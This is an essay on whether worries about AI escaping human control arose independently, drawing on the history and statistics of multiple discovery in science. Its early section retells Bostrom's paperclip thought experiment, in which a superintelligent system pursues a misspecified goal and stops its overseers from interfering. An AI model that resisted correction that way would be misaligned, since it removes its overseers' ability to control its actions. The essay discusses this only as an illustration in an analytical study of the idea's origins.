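# Multiple Discovery and AI Risk: How to Judge Whether Thinkers Reached the Concern Independently

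## Why does it matter whether AI risk was thought of independently?

The worry that machines might one day outdo people and slip out of their control is older than the electronic computer. The writer Samuel Butler published a version of it in 1863, the mathematician Alan Turing voiced another in a lecture in 1951, and since the 1990s whole institutes have grown up around it. Some of the people who gave the warning appear to have reached it without help from the others. If they did, the worry belongs among what sociologists of science call multiple discoveries, of which the calculus of Newton and Leibniz is the standard example. Robert K. Merton, the sociologist most closely associated with the subject, used the word *multiple* for a discovery or idea that two or more people reach independently, and *singleton* for one that a single person or team makes only once. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom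 later gave *singleton* an unrelated meaning, one supreme authority over the whole world, and writers on AI mostly use it his way.)

Whether thinkers reached the concern independently affects who deserves credit, but it matters mostly because independent agreement is persuasive. Five people who reach the same conclusion separately make a stronger impression than one person who has persuaded four others. People who take AI risk seriously therefore tend to trace the concern to many respectable thinkers, while some who distrust it trace it to a single, less respectable group.

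### What the concern consists of

"AI risk" can mean many things, from biased software to mass unemployment. The control concern is the narrower worry that machines more capable than people may act against human interests and resist correction. It consists of four claims. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells a story of Bostrom's that illustrates all four. In the story, someone tells a superintelligent system, one much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, to make as many paperclips as it can.

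- *Surpassing*: machines may exceed human ability. The system plans better than the engineers who built it.
- *Goal mismatch*: machines may do what people specified and not what people wanted. The owners wanted a supply of paperclips, and the system starts to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory.
- *Failed correction*: people may be unable to stop the machines in time. The system keeps its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.
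- *Catastrophe*: humanity may lose control of its future or die out. The Earth's inhabitants go into the factory along with everything else.

A person can hold some of these claims and reject the rest. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts the claim about surpassing and predicts that the "singularity", the point at which technical progress becomes too rapid to follow, will come in 2045. Yet Burden and colleagues describe him as much more optimistic than most about humanity's ability to stay in charge. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that somebody "warned about AI" unless they also know which of the four claims the warning contained.

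### Two accounts of where it came from

On one account, the concern comes out of mainstream science. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this case briefly in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which lists Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Good was a statistician, and Minsky was one of the founders of AI research. Dafoe and Russell credited Wiener in particular with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

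Burden and colleagues give a longer and more mixed history. They start with Turing and Good, describe most of the thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative, and then treat Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the main figures. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI.

The other account begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's transhumanist milieu. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, defines transhumanism as the belief that people should develop and use human enhancement technologies, which might bring anything from indefinitely long lives to new senses. The philosopher Émile Torres defines it as a project to re-engineer the species into a superior race of "posthumans", and regards it as a form of eugenics. Its link to the fear of machines is social, since that fear is not part of either definition. From about 1990, transhumanists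 met on mailing lists, in institutes and at conferences, and superhuman AI was one of the things they discussed there.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movements they trace to this origin: transhumanism, Extropianism (its first organised form), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements form a continuous tradition from the late 1980s to the present. On this view, the "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and the "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, share one vision of a technological paradise and differ over the odds of reaching it. Torres also says that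 longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety, and points to funders such as Jaan Tallinn, who was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two institutes concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru recalled that ten years earlier the people who talked this way were fringe, and many in the field laughed at them. Since then, she said, they had moved to the forefront of funding. Torres spent years as a longtermist before turning against the movement. Gebru lost a job after raising concerns about language models, and she thinks talk of apocalypse helps others dismiss those concerns.

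Their 2024 academic article on the bundle has a somewhat different focus. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the article examines how artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) became a dominant goal of the industry, and traces that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. This thesis is about why people want to build such machines. It bears on why people fear them only with the further claim that the hope and the fear have the same origins.

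Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a more restrained case in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, that has formed since the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad). They call these ideas foundational to the field of AI safety. They study the community through its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and note how much one donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, did to enlarge it in 2022.

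Supporters of the movement agree with much of the second account, though they tell it more fondly. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts Yudkowsky among the very active and influential members of the Extropians mailing list, and calls that list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Critics of the TESCREAL label object to grouping the beliefs together. Brennan describes them as loosely connected and asks whether the term is informative. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, doubts that the AI safety community introduced the public to the idea of AI risk, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had already made murderous computers widely familiar.

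The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Dafoe and Russell are discussing who stated the idea early, while Ahmed and colleagues are discussing who built a field around it, and both can be right. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning and a few lines later cites Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of the present field, without treating the two as contradictory. Money can explain why the idea spread after 2000, but not why Butler had it in 1863.

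The real conflict is over whether well-known living researchers with no transhumanist past who come to share the worry worked it out alone, took it from Wiener, or picked it up from the networks. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had been outside the bundle until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and then suddenly changed his mind. Torres recalled how hard the movement had once found it to persuade people like Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Both Gebru and Torres oppose the view that Bengio and Hinton came to hold, and Gebru admitted that she was still trying to understand what had happened. But if their recollections are accurate, such people agree with the movement partly because it persuaded them.

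### Eminent names as an argument

Dafoe and Russell's reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni shows how a list of famous names can support an argument. Etzioni had published an article in *MIT Technology Review* with a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", which he considered beyond the foreseeable horizon and so no cause for alarm. He had also quoted an unnamed colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called this an ad hominem attack, and Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for the quotation. They also pointed out that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried.

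Dafoe and Russell cite the four luminaries at this point in their argument to support a modest point, that one can warn of a danger without thinking it imminent. To their knowledge, none of the four ever said that superintelligent AI was imminent. But by calling them "luminaries", Dafoe and Russell also show readers who are tempted to write Bostrom off as a crank that founders of the field had the same worry. As an answer to a personal attack, that seems fair enough.

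A list of eminent people who share the worry is much weaker as a reason to believe it, because eminent experts can be wrong. Dafoe and Russell give an example. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, whom they call perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the prospect of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Their article also cites a survey, which is better evidence than a list of names because it also counts experts who disagree. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

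The fullest collection of early cases, a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, contains material for both accounts of origin. Muehlhauser worked with Yudkowsky and belonged to the newer movement. His list has thirteen dated entries and twelve principal authors, and runs from Butler in 1863 to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. Three entries cover Good alone. Four of the authors are included for a play or story, among them Karel Čapek, in whose 1921 play robots kill all but one human. For the years after 1993, Muehlhauser pointed to the Extropians list, where, he wrote, people first proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public.

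A reader asked whether such scholarship was worth the time, since it did little to tell anyone what to do about AI. Muehlhauser answered that his assistants had done most of the work, that the history might reduce hero worship, and that it could help people predict how often others "independently come to conclusions about AI risk". The last reason treats the timeline as data, and a commenter soon objected that the list was cherry-picked. It left out all the clever people who were sceptical, who he thought were the vast majority of those remotely qualified to judge. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where his timeline stops. The commenter replied that nobody argues against an idea until it has become popular, and that before then people simply hold other opinions. A third participant said that one could act on the complaint only if critical writings from before 1993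 existed.

Muehlhauser's question was reasonable for compiling a bibliography, but the commenter made the stronger point about estimating how often people arrive at the control concern. That estimate requires knowing how many people thought seriously about intelligent machines without reaching the concern, and most of them will have left no essay saying so.

The timeline's rule for inclusion is another problem. Muehlhauser set out to list significant *novel* ideas, so most people who reached an old idea separately appear only under an "also see" or are left out, though these are the people a student of multiples wants to count. When a reader proposed *The Terminator*, the reply was that it had introduced no important new idea. The one clear exception is the 1966 entry, where Muehlhauser listed a novel by D. F. Jones beside a text by a writer named Cade and remarked that both had argued the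 same thing that year. He did not say whether either man knew of the other. The timeline also omits Wiener, the central figure in Dafoe and Russell's account.

Muehlhauser's preface is also in tension with his defence. He wrote in it that the ideas had developed as they passed "from mind to mind" over many decades. That describes inheritance rather than independent discovery, and a list of dates is equally consistent with both.

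### The historical question and the evidential one

The discussion so far has mixed two questions. The first is whether different people thought of AI risk independently, which we can answer from letters, footnotes, lecture lists and friendships. The second is whether independent origins would make the idea any more credible, which is a question about evidence that historical records can't settle.

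Both questions are separate from whether the control concern is true. That depends on what machines will be able to do, how they will pursue goals and whether people can correct them, not on who raised the concern first. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its source the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which is sound despite his views. Even if Gebru and Torres were entirely right about the ancestry of AI safety, critics would still need to answer the paperclip argument on its merits. Some try to address the concern this way. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, and want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how societies embed AI in their institutions. The strength of their objection does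 not depend on whether anyone besides Turing raised the concern.

A respectable origin also does little to show that the concern is correct. Turing and Wiener had no superintelligent machine to examine, so they reasoned from what they knew about computation and control, and eminent people fairly often reason their way to false conclusions.

Origin matters to a reader who cannot check the arguments and has to rely on the judgement of those who have. Such a reader needs to know what each person's belief is based on. If Wiener and Good each thought the problem through, the reader has two pieces of reasoning to rely on, rather than the one they would have if Good merely repeated Wiener. Insularity matters for a similar reason. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities,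 and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. If fewer outsiders have tested an argument, that is a reason to test it harder, but it does not show that the argument fails.

The historical and evidential questions can also have different answers. Two people who never heard of each other may both have grown up on stories of rebellious robots, in which case their agreement may reflect the influence of those stories more than any real danger from machines. A sceptic who learns the argument from someone else, tries to refute it and fails has not discovered it independently, but has still added some evidence for it.

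## What is known about how often discoveries are made independently?

Muehlhauser hoped that a history of the AI concern would help people predict how often others arrive at it independently. Scholars have asked the same question about discoveries in science and technology for more than a century. At first they had only lists of striking examples, which made independent discovery look normal, almost a law of history. Later researchers surveyed scientists and searched large archives of papers and patents, and they found much lower rates for ordinary work than the lists suggest.

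### The first lists

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used multiple discoveries to argue that heredity does not explain the growth of civilisation. He accepted that people inherit talent, but thought that every large population produces talented people at about the same rate, so talent cannot explain why a discovery arrives in one century rather than another. He attributed the timing to changes in the knowledge that talented people grow up with.

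Kroeber's chief example was natural selection. Charles Darwin had held back the idea for twenty years when a short statement of it by Alfred Russel Wallace pushed him to publish. Kroeber argued that if both men had died before publishing, others who were close to the theory would soon have supplied it. He made the same argument about genetics. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity appeared in 1865 and made no impression. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each rediscovered his laws within a few weeks. Kroeber thought that without these three, six others would have announced the laws within a year. He also listed many pairs of people who made the same discovery, among them Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele for oxygen, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier for the prediction of Neptune.

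Kroeber's evidence did not justify so much confidence. Mendel had found the laws of heredity thirty-five years early. Kroeber answered that the discovery really dates from 1900, because it could not have happened before then. Under that rule, an idea that comes early and fails to spread does not qualify as a discovery, so hardly any case could count against him. His list is also uneven. It ends with the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in one summer, but Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott knew they were racing each other.

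Kroeber wrote that the world's immediate acceptance of natural selection "proves nothing as to the intrinsic truth of the concept". It shows only that the world was ready for the idea. This distinction between an idea's acceptance and its truth matters for AI risk.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, was the electric railway not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed?

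The example is persuasive because anyone could see both components, and combining them took no rare insight. But it benefits from hindsight, since Ogburn and Thomas could list only the combinations that somebody had made, not the equally obvious ones that nobody tried. They also thought that an invention becomes inevitable only once its preconditions are in place, and that nobody can know this in advance.

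### Merton's hypothesis

Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas focused on discoveries with several discoverers. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) examined those that seem to have only one. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog series *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that look like singletons. On this view, singletons need a special explanation because multiples are the normal case.

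Publication can hide how often discoveries would be made independently, because it can stop others from finishing the same work. Suppose three laboratories are a few months away from the same result and one of them publishes. The other two drop the work or turn it into something else, leaving little for a historian to find, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been three. By contrast, Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many unpublished discoveries that nobody else knew of when he died, and other people made them again.

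Scientists behave as if they expect rivals. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described researchers who hide the early stages of their work and then rush to publish to establish a claim. In the United States, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange existed partly to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had already done the work.

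Merton still thought genius mattered. In his view, a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of less gifted scientists, each finding a part of it. On this account, geniuses speed science up, but no single genius is indispensable. He based this argument partly on the many multiple discoveries in which undoubted geniuses had taken part.

Merton worked from 264 multiple discoveries, which *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) dates to between 1600 and 1950. He also noticed that several people, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, had arrived at the theory of multiple discovery independently. Yet forty years after Ogburn and Thomas, hardly anyone had developed it further.

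The words "in principle" make the hypothesis hard to test. A discovery made by three people supports it, but one made by a single person doesn't necessarily count against it, because others may have been working toward the same result and stopped when it was published. To find out whether this is common, a historian would need to know who else was working on the problem.

Merton himself warned that we ordinarily know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Nobody could therefore say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. He concluded that if funders regard duplicate projects as waste and pay for only one, a discovery that looked inevitable may not be made, at least for a while. This weakens his theory more than he acknowledged, because "inevitable"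 now means "likely if enough able people try", and nobody knew how many people were enough.

Merton also welcomed duplication because scientists overlook many published findings, as they overlooked Mendel's, and a second or third discovery gives them another chance to notice. He thought repeated discovery also helps to confirm a finding, though he added that people occasionally arrive at the same error independently.

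### A model based on chance

It may be that multiples need no deep explanation at all. Suppose that a thousand ideas are ready for discovery and that scientists make a thousand successful attempts, each of which lands on one of the ideas at random. Some ideas will attract two or three attempts and others none. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price treated multiples in roughly this way in 1963, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the approach from 1978. If μ is the average number of discoverers per idea, the probability that an idea has exactly k discoverers is

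P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use to model the number of events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate.

When there are as many attempts as ideas, μ is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1/(e × k!). An idea then has a 1/e, or 37 percent, chance of having no discoverer and the same chance of having exactly one. The chance of two discoverers is half that, or 18 percent, and the chance of three or more is 8 percent. The table compares these chances with those for a much lower and a much higher average.

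| μ | Never found | Found once | Found twice | Found three or more times | Multiples as a share of all ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 8% | 88% | 97% |

Chance alone can thus produce many multiples. At μ = 1, more than two in five of the ideas that anyone finds have more than one discoverer, although over a third of all ideas go unfound. A long list of multiples therefore does not prove that discoveries are inevitable. For nearly every idea to find a discoverer, μ would have to be closer to 5, and pairs would then be rarer than groups of five. Yet most of Kroeber's examples are pairs. Merton could reply that publication had stopped the other three potential discoverers, which is possible, but his argument would then depend again on races that nobody recorded.

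A thousand ideas at μ = 1 yield 264 multiples, which is also the number Merton worked from. The match is a coincidence, because he did not draw his cases from a pool of a thousand ideas and could as easily have stopped at 200.

A proper test compares how often groups of each size occur. At μ = 1, triples should be a third as common as pairs, and quadruples a quarter as common as triples. Simonton reported that the historical lists fit a Poisson distribution well. If so, chance is enough to explain the group sizes, but other mechanisms would produce the same sizes, so the fit doesn't show that discoveries happen by chance. In computer simulations, several versions of the model, including some in which scientists hear of one another's successes and failures, produce the same spread of group sizes but different numbers of ideas that nobody ever finds. The claim that discoveries are inevitable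 depends on how many ideas are never found, which no list can record. The lists also leave out discoveries made only once, so the 37 percent is extrapolated from the curve to a range where there is no data.

In 1983, Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a rival model in which each discovery lowers the chance that it will be made again, because news spreads and other people stop looking. This puts Merton's point about publication into mathematical form. If the model is right, a small number of repeat discoveries may reflect how fast news travels more than how few people could have made the discovery.

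More recent work casts doubt on both models. Li and colleagues compared the Poisson curve with Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 cases from 1350 to 1990 that Simonton had gathered, and 880 from a modern archive of protein structures. Each collection had a long tail, with more large groups than the Poisson formula predicts. A model in which news of a discovery discourages repetition should produce even fewer large groups, so Brannigan and Wanner's idea cannot explain the tail either.

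The most likely reason is that a few ideas attract many discoverers while most attract hardly any. Li and colleagues take their result as support for Merton's belief that discoveries are inevitable, but a simple calculation points against it. If every idea has a μ of 1, 8 percent of ideas have three or more discoverers and 37 percent have none. If half of all ideas have a μ of 0.2 and the other half a μ of 1.8, the average is still 1, but those shares rise to 14 and 49 percent. A long tail of famous multiples can therefore occur alongside a larger number of ideas that nobody has.

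### Measured rates

The lists of multiple discoveries can't be used to calculate how often discoveries are made independently, because their compilers did not try to survey all ideas. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be almost half of 300 inventions but only about 0.05% of 300,000. Muehlhauser's timeline of AI warnings has the same defect, as one of his commenters noticed.

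Lists of multiple discoveries also include a disproportionate number that led to disputes, which are easier to find but not representative of discoveries in general. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Bell Telephone and Western Union then spent millions of dollars on a dispute that lasted until 1879. Two obscure chemists who find the same minor result seldom go to court, so their case is less likely to be listed. Merton thought that scientists care about priority far more than they admit. When a biography described a scientist as indifferent to priority, he expected to find a priority dispute within a few dozen pages, and he found one in a biography of the surgeon William Halsted. Despite his supposed indifference, Halsted had written that he anticipated a rival's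 work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to count the duplicates in a whole population of projects, papers or patents. The oldest attempt that Clancy reviews is a survey of 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966, which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974. Of those who answered, 63 percent said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once in their career, and 16 percent said that it had happened more than once. Somebody had already anticipated the current project of 1.2 percent. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects and doubles this figure to about 2.5 percent per project. That is compatible with the career figure, because someone who takes on forty projects, each with a 2.5 percent risk, has a 64 percent chance of being anticipated at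 least once. The survey relied on scientists to decide what counted as the same discovery, and it missed anyone who had not yet heard of a rival.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used deposits in the Protein Data Bank to identify teams working on the same protein, even when one team published first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally deposit each shape in the data bank before publishing it. The data bank keeps the shape confidential until the paper appears. Counting closely related proteins as the same, Hill and Stein found that 2.9 percent of proteins involved more than one team between 1999 and 2017. Merton's theory would lead one to expect many more. Their method comes closer than any list to counting the multiples that publication cuts short, but it misses teams that gave up before they had a structure to deposit.

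Another method is to count how often a new technical term first appears in more than one paper in the same year. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues did this in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020). They took 6,456 papers by people interested in that field, which applies evolutionary biology to medicine, and identified technical terms that first appeared between 2007 and 2011. By Clancy's account, 3,488 of the new terms appeared again in at least one later year, and 197 of those, or 5.6 percent, had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks the true figure is closer to 2 or 3 percent, because the count includes cases where the same author used a new term in two papers.

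Painter and colleagues then focused on five terms that appeared in every later year, among them "epigenome" and "exome". Twenty-two papers had introduced these terms, and 19 of them passed a test of independence, meaning they shared no authors and did not cite one another. Thirteen of the 19 also had no references in common. But the terms were new only to evolutionary medicine. Two researchers who each introduced "exome" to the field had both learned it from geneticists, so the study mostly measures independent borrowing. It also cannot rule out influence through conversations, conference talks or unpublished drafts, and Painter and colleagues acknowledge that scholars can influence one another through many channels.

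Two other sources give far lower numbers. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "paper twins", pairs that other papers repeatedly cite together in the same bracket. He found 10,927 pairs, many with similar wording and dates, and often printed back to back in the same journal. In INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard explains that the method depends on science letting several teams share credit, which patent law does not allow. The pairs make up well under a tenth of one percent of PubMed's 29.3 million papers. But Bikard could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and he had the full text of at least three papers citing both. Most of PubMed's papers may therefore never have been eligible, which makes his collection better for studying twins than for estimating how common they are.

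The patent figures rely on an American rule that, until 2013, gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously counts every one as independent invention and divides the total by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years. This gives a rate of 0.02 percent, about a hundredth of the rate for proteins. The gap probably has much to do with definitions, since a legal claim to the same invention is a stricter standard than work on a closely related protein. Inventors also have good reason to search for existing patents before they spend money on a duplicate.

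#### If nobody had published

Clancy uses the rate at which two people make the same discovery at about the same time to estimate whether anyone would eventually have had an idea if its first discoverer had not. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 percent risk that somebody else will publish first. If the researcher drops the idea and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next twenty years is 0.97 to 0.98 raised to the twentieth power, or 54 to 67 percent. If the project takes two years, that chance rises to between 74 and 82 percent. So an ordinary idea that its first discoverer drops will more likely than not still be unpublished twenty years later.

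The weak point is the assumption that the chance of discovery is the same every year. The chance could rise as knowledge accumulates, because an idea that was hard to see in one decade may be obvious in the next, as the electric railway was once there were motors. It could also fall, because a field may move on to other ideas.

A change in patent rules offers a more direct test of how much publication matters. In 2000 the American patent office began publishing most applications eighteen months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Clancy cites Sonja Lück and colleagues, who compared applications from just before and just after the change and found that earlier disclosure cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 percent. Publication therefore prevents some duplicates, as Merton supposed, but most of the overlap persisted,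 perhaps partly because patents are hard to search. A scientist who follows a few journals closely probably hears about rivals sooner.

#### Parallel work and personal contact

Each of these counts may also include people who influenced one another. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers who develop mobile phone standards, a setting with unusually good records. They compared attendance lists from 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, covering 939 participants from 53 firms, with the patents that followed. Firms that had received the same information at a meeting were more likely to produce similar inventions afterwards. The effect was stronger when the inventors had attended in person, which raised the likelihood of similar inventions by a factor of up to about five, though it still reached at most 2.3 percentage points. Someone who saw only the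 patents might have counted these inventions as independent.

#### Important ideas

Clancy makes an exception in the subtitle for ideas that people know will be big, writing that independent discovery is relatively common among them. This is plausible, since a problem that everyone recognises as important attracts more people, which raises μ. It would also explain why the famous lists and the modern rates give such different impressions.

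The recent evidence on important discoveries is suggestive but rough. Li and colleagues looked for breakthroughs with the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. For any paper, they count the later papers that cite it without its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j) and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

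A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper but not its predecessors. The team took 12,564 papers published from 1900 to 2020 with at least a hundred citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that had displaced the same predecessor as multiples. As a check, they found that highly disruptive papers belong to the same field as the work they displace in 62 percent of cases, compared with the 1.5 percent expected by chance.

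But two papers can replace the same predecessor with different ideas, and one may have learned from the other. The double helix illustrates the second problem. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently in 1953, the same year James Watson and Francis Crick published their model. Yet Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick finished the model. Alonzo Church and Turing are a better example of independent discovery. They separately reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof, Church in 1936 with a notation for functions and Turing soon afterwards with an imaginary machine.

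The index also misses real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that a single citation between twin papers can, in the extreme case, lower a score from 1 to −1, the lowest possible. Their substitute compares a paper's place among its ancestors in the citation network with its place among its descendants. They tried both measures on landmark work, including 302 Nobel-winning papers, and examined the ten papers on which the measures disagreed most. All ten belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, but Kim and colleagues also use that term when the same authors spread one result over two papers. Because the ten were picked for this disagreement, they cannot show how much more often important discoveries have several discoverers than ordinary ones do.

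The warnings about AI do not fit neatly into either class. The measured rates are for specialised results, and mostly cover the year or two before someone publishes. Imagining that a machine cleverer than its makers might disobey them requires no laboratory and little training, so a great many people could have had the idea, and they had more than a century to do so. Both facts make independent discovery more likely than a figure of 3 percent suggests. But later thinkers also had time to read earlier ones, and there are no patent records to show which of them did.

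### Communities cut off from each other

The best test of whether discoveries are inevitable would be to split one scientific community in two and see whether both halves made the same discoveries. Political events have twice created something close to this experiment, and Clancy describes how economists have interpreted the results.

The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, which divided scientists into an Allied camp and a camp around Germany. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped until well after the war. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. To see what happened to the content of research, they translated the titles of papers into English, reduced the words to their stems and used a statistical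 technique to identify different words that belong to the same topic. They then compared each paper with the five most similar titles from each camp.

Before 1914, American papers resembled German papers about as closely as they resembled other American papers. Once the First World War began, papers from the two sides became less similar every year. The divergence stopped when journals circulated between the two sides again, but their work did not fully converge, and relations stayed cold.

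The two camps started from the same literature in 1914, but their research diverged within a few years, which suggests that the state of knowledge alone does not determine what scientists do next. However, the study measures what scientists worked on, not what they were capable of finding. Isolation was also not the only change, since governments on both sides put scientists to work on military problems, which may have differed between the camps.

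George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how American mathematicians were affected when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became easily available in the West. During the Cold War, the two countries had specialised in different areas. Andrei Kolmogorov had done important work on probability from the 1930s onwards and built up a school in Moscow that attracted gifted students. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem of David Hilbert's as a teenager and opened up the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest, which Borjas and Doran attributed to the United States having no pair like Kolmogorov and Arnold. Kroeber would have objected to this explanation because it makes the direction of a science depend on who happened to teach whom.

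Some results stayed known to only one side for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems. Stories like this are a biased sample, because a result that both sides already had would have surprised nobody and made no news. The citations are firmer evidence. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often once the isolation ended, which suggests that they had not already discovered everything useful in those papers independently.

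It is harder to say how much the Americans had missed. If Clancy's figure of 2 to 3 percent a year held for a community in complete isolation, most Soviet discoveries should have been unknown in America, and their arrival should have transformed American mathematics. Clancy, who says the subject is far outside his expertise, sees no clear sign of such a change in Borjas and Doran's paper. The newcomers had a large effect on American mathematicians' careers, but the total number of papers and the citations to them did not change much. Perhaps the Americans had already made more of the Soviet discoveries than the rate implies, or some had reached them earlier, since the separation was never complete.

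Some discoveries were duplicated despite isolation. In the 1960s Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at essentially the same measure in the United States. All three built on the theory of computation that Church and Turing had published in the 1930s, before the Iron Curtain divided Europe.

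## When do two thinkers count as having had the same idea?

Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin are an easy case because mathematicians can check that their ideas agree. Changing the programming language used to define the complexity of a string changes the answer by no more than a fixed amount. Warnings about machines are written in ordinary prose and cannot be checked this way. Whether Butler and Turing had the same idea depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, and someone who requires very little similarity will find agreement almost everywhere.

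### Loose labels

Lists of multiple discoveries are long partly because they describe the discoveries vaguely. In a passage that *Simultaneous Invention* reproduces, Ogburn and Thomas list at least six inventors of the thermometer and at least nine claimants to the telescope. But the word "thermometer" covers both open tubes of air, whose readings drift with the weather, and sealed tubes of liquid with a fixed scale. Someone who had built an open tube still had much to discover before he could build a sealed one.

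In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas's list was based on confusing a class of inventions with the particular inventions in it. When five men build five different steamboats, it shows that many people wanted to drive boats with steam, but the men have not all made the same invention.

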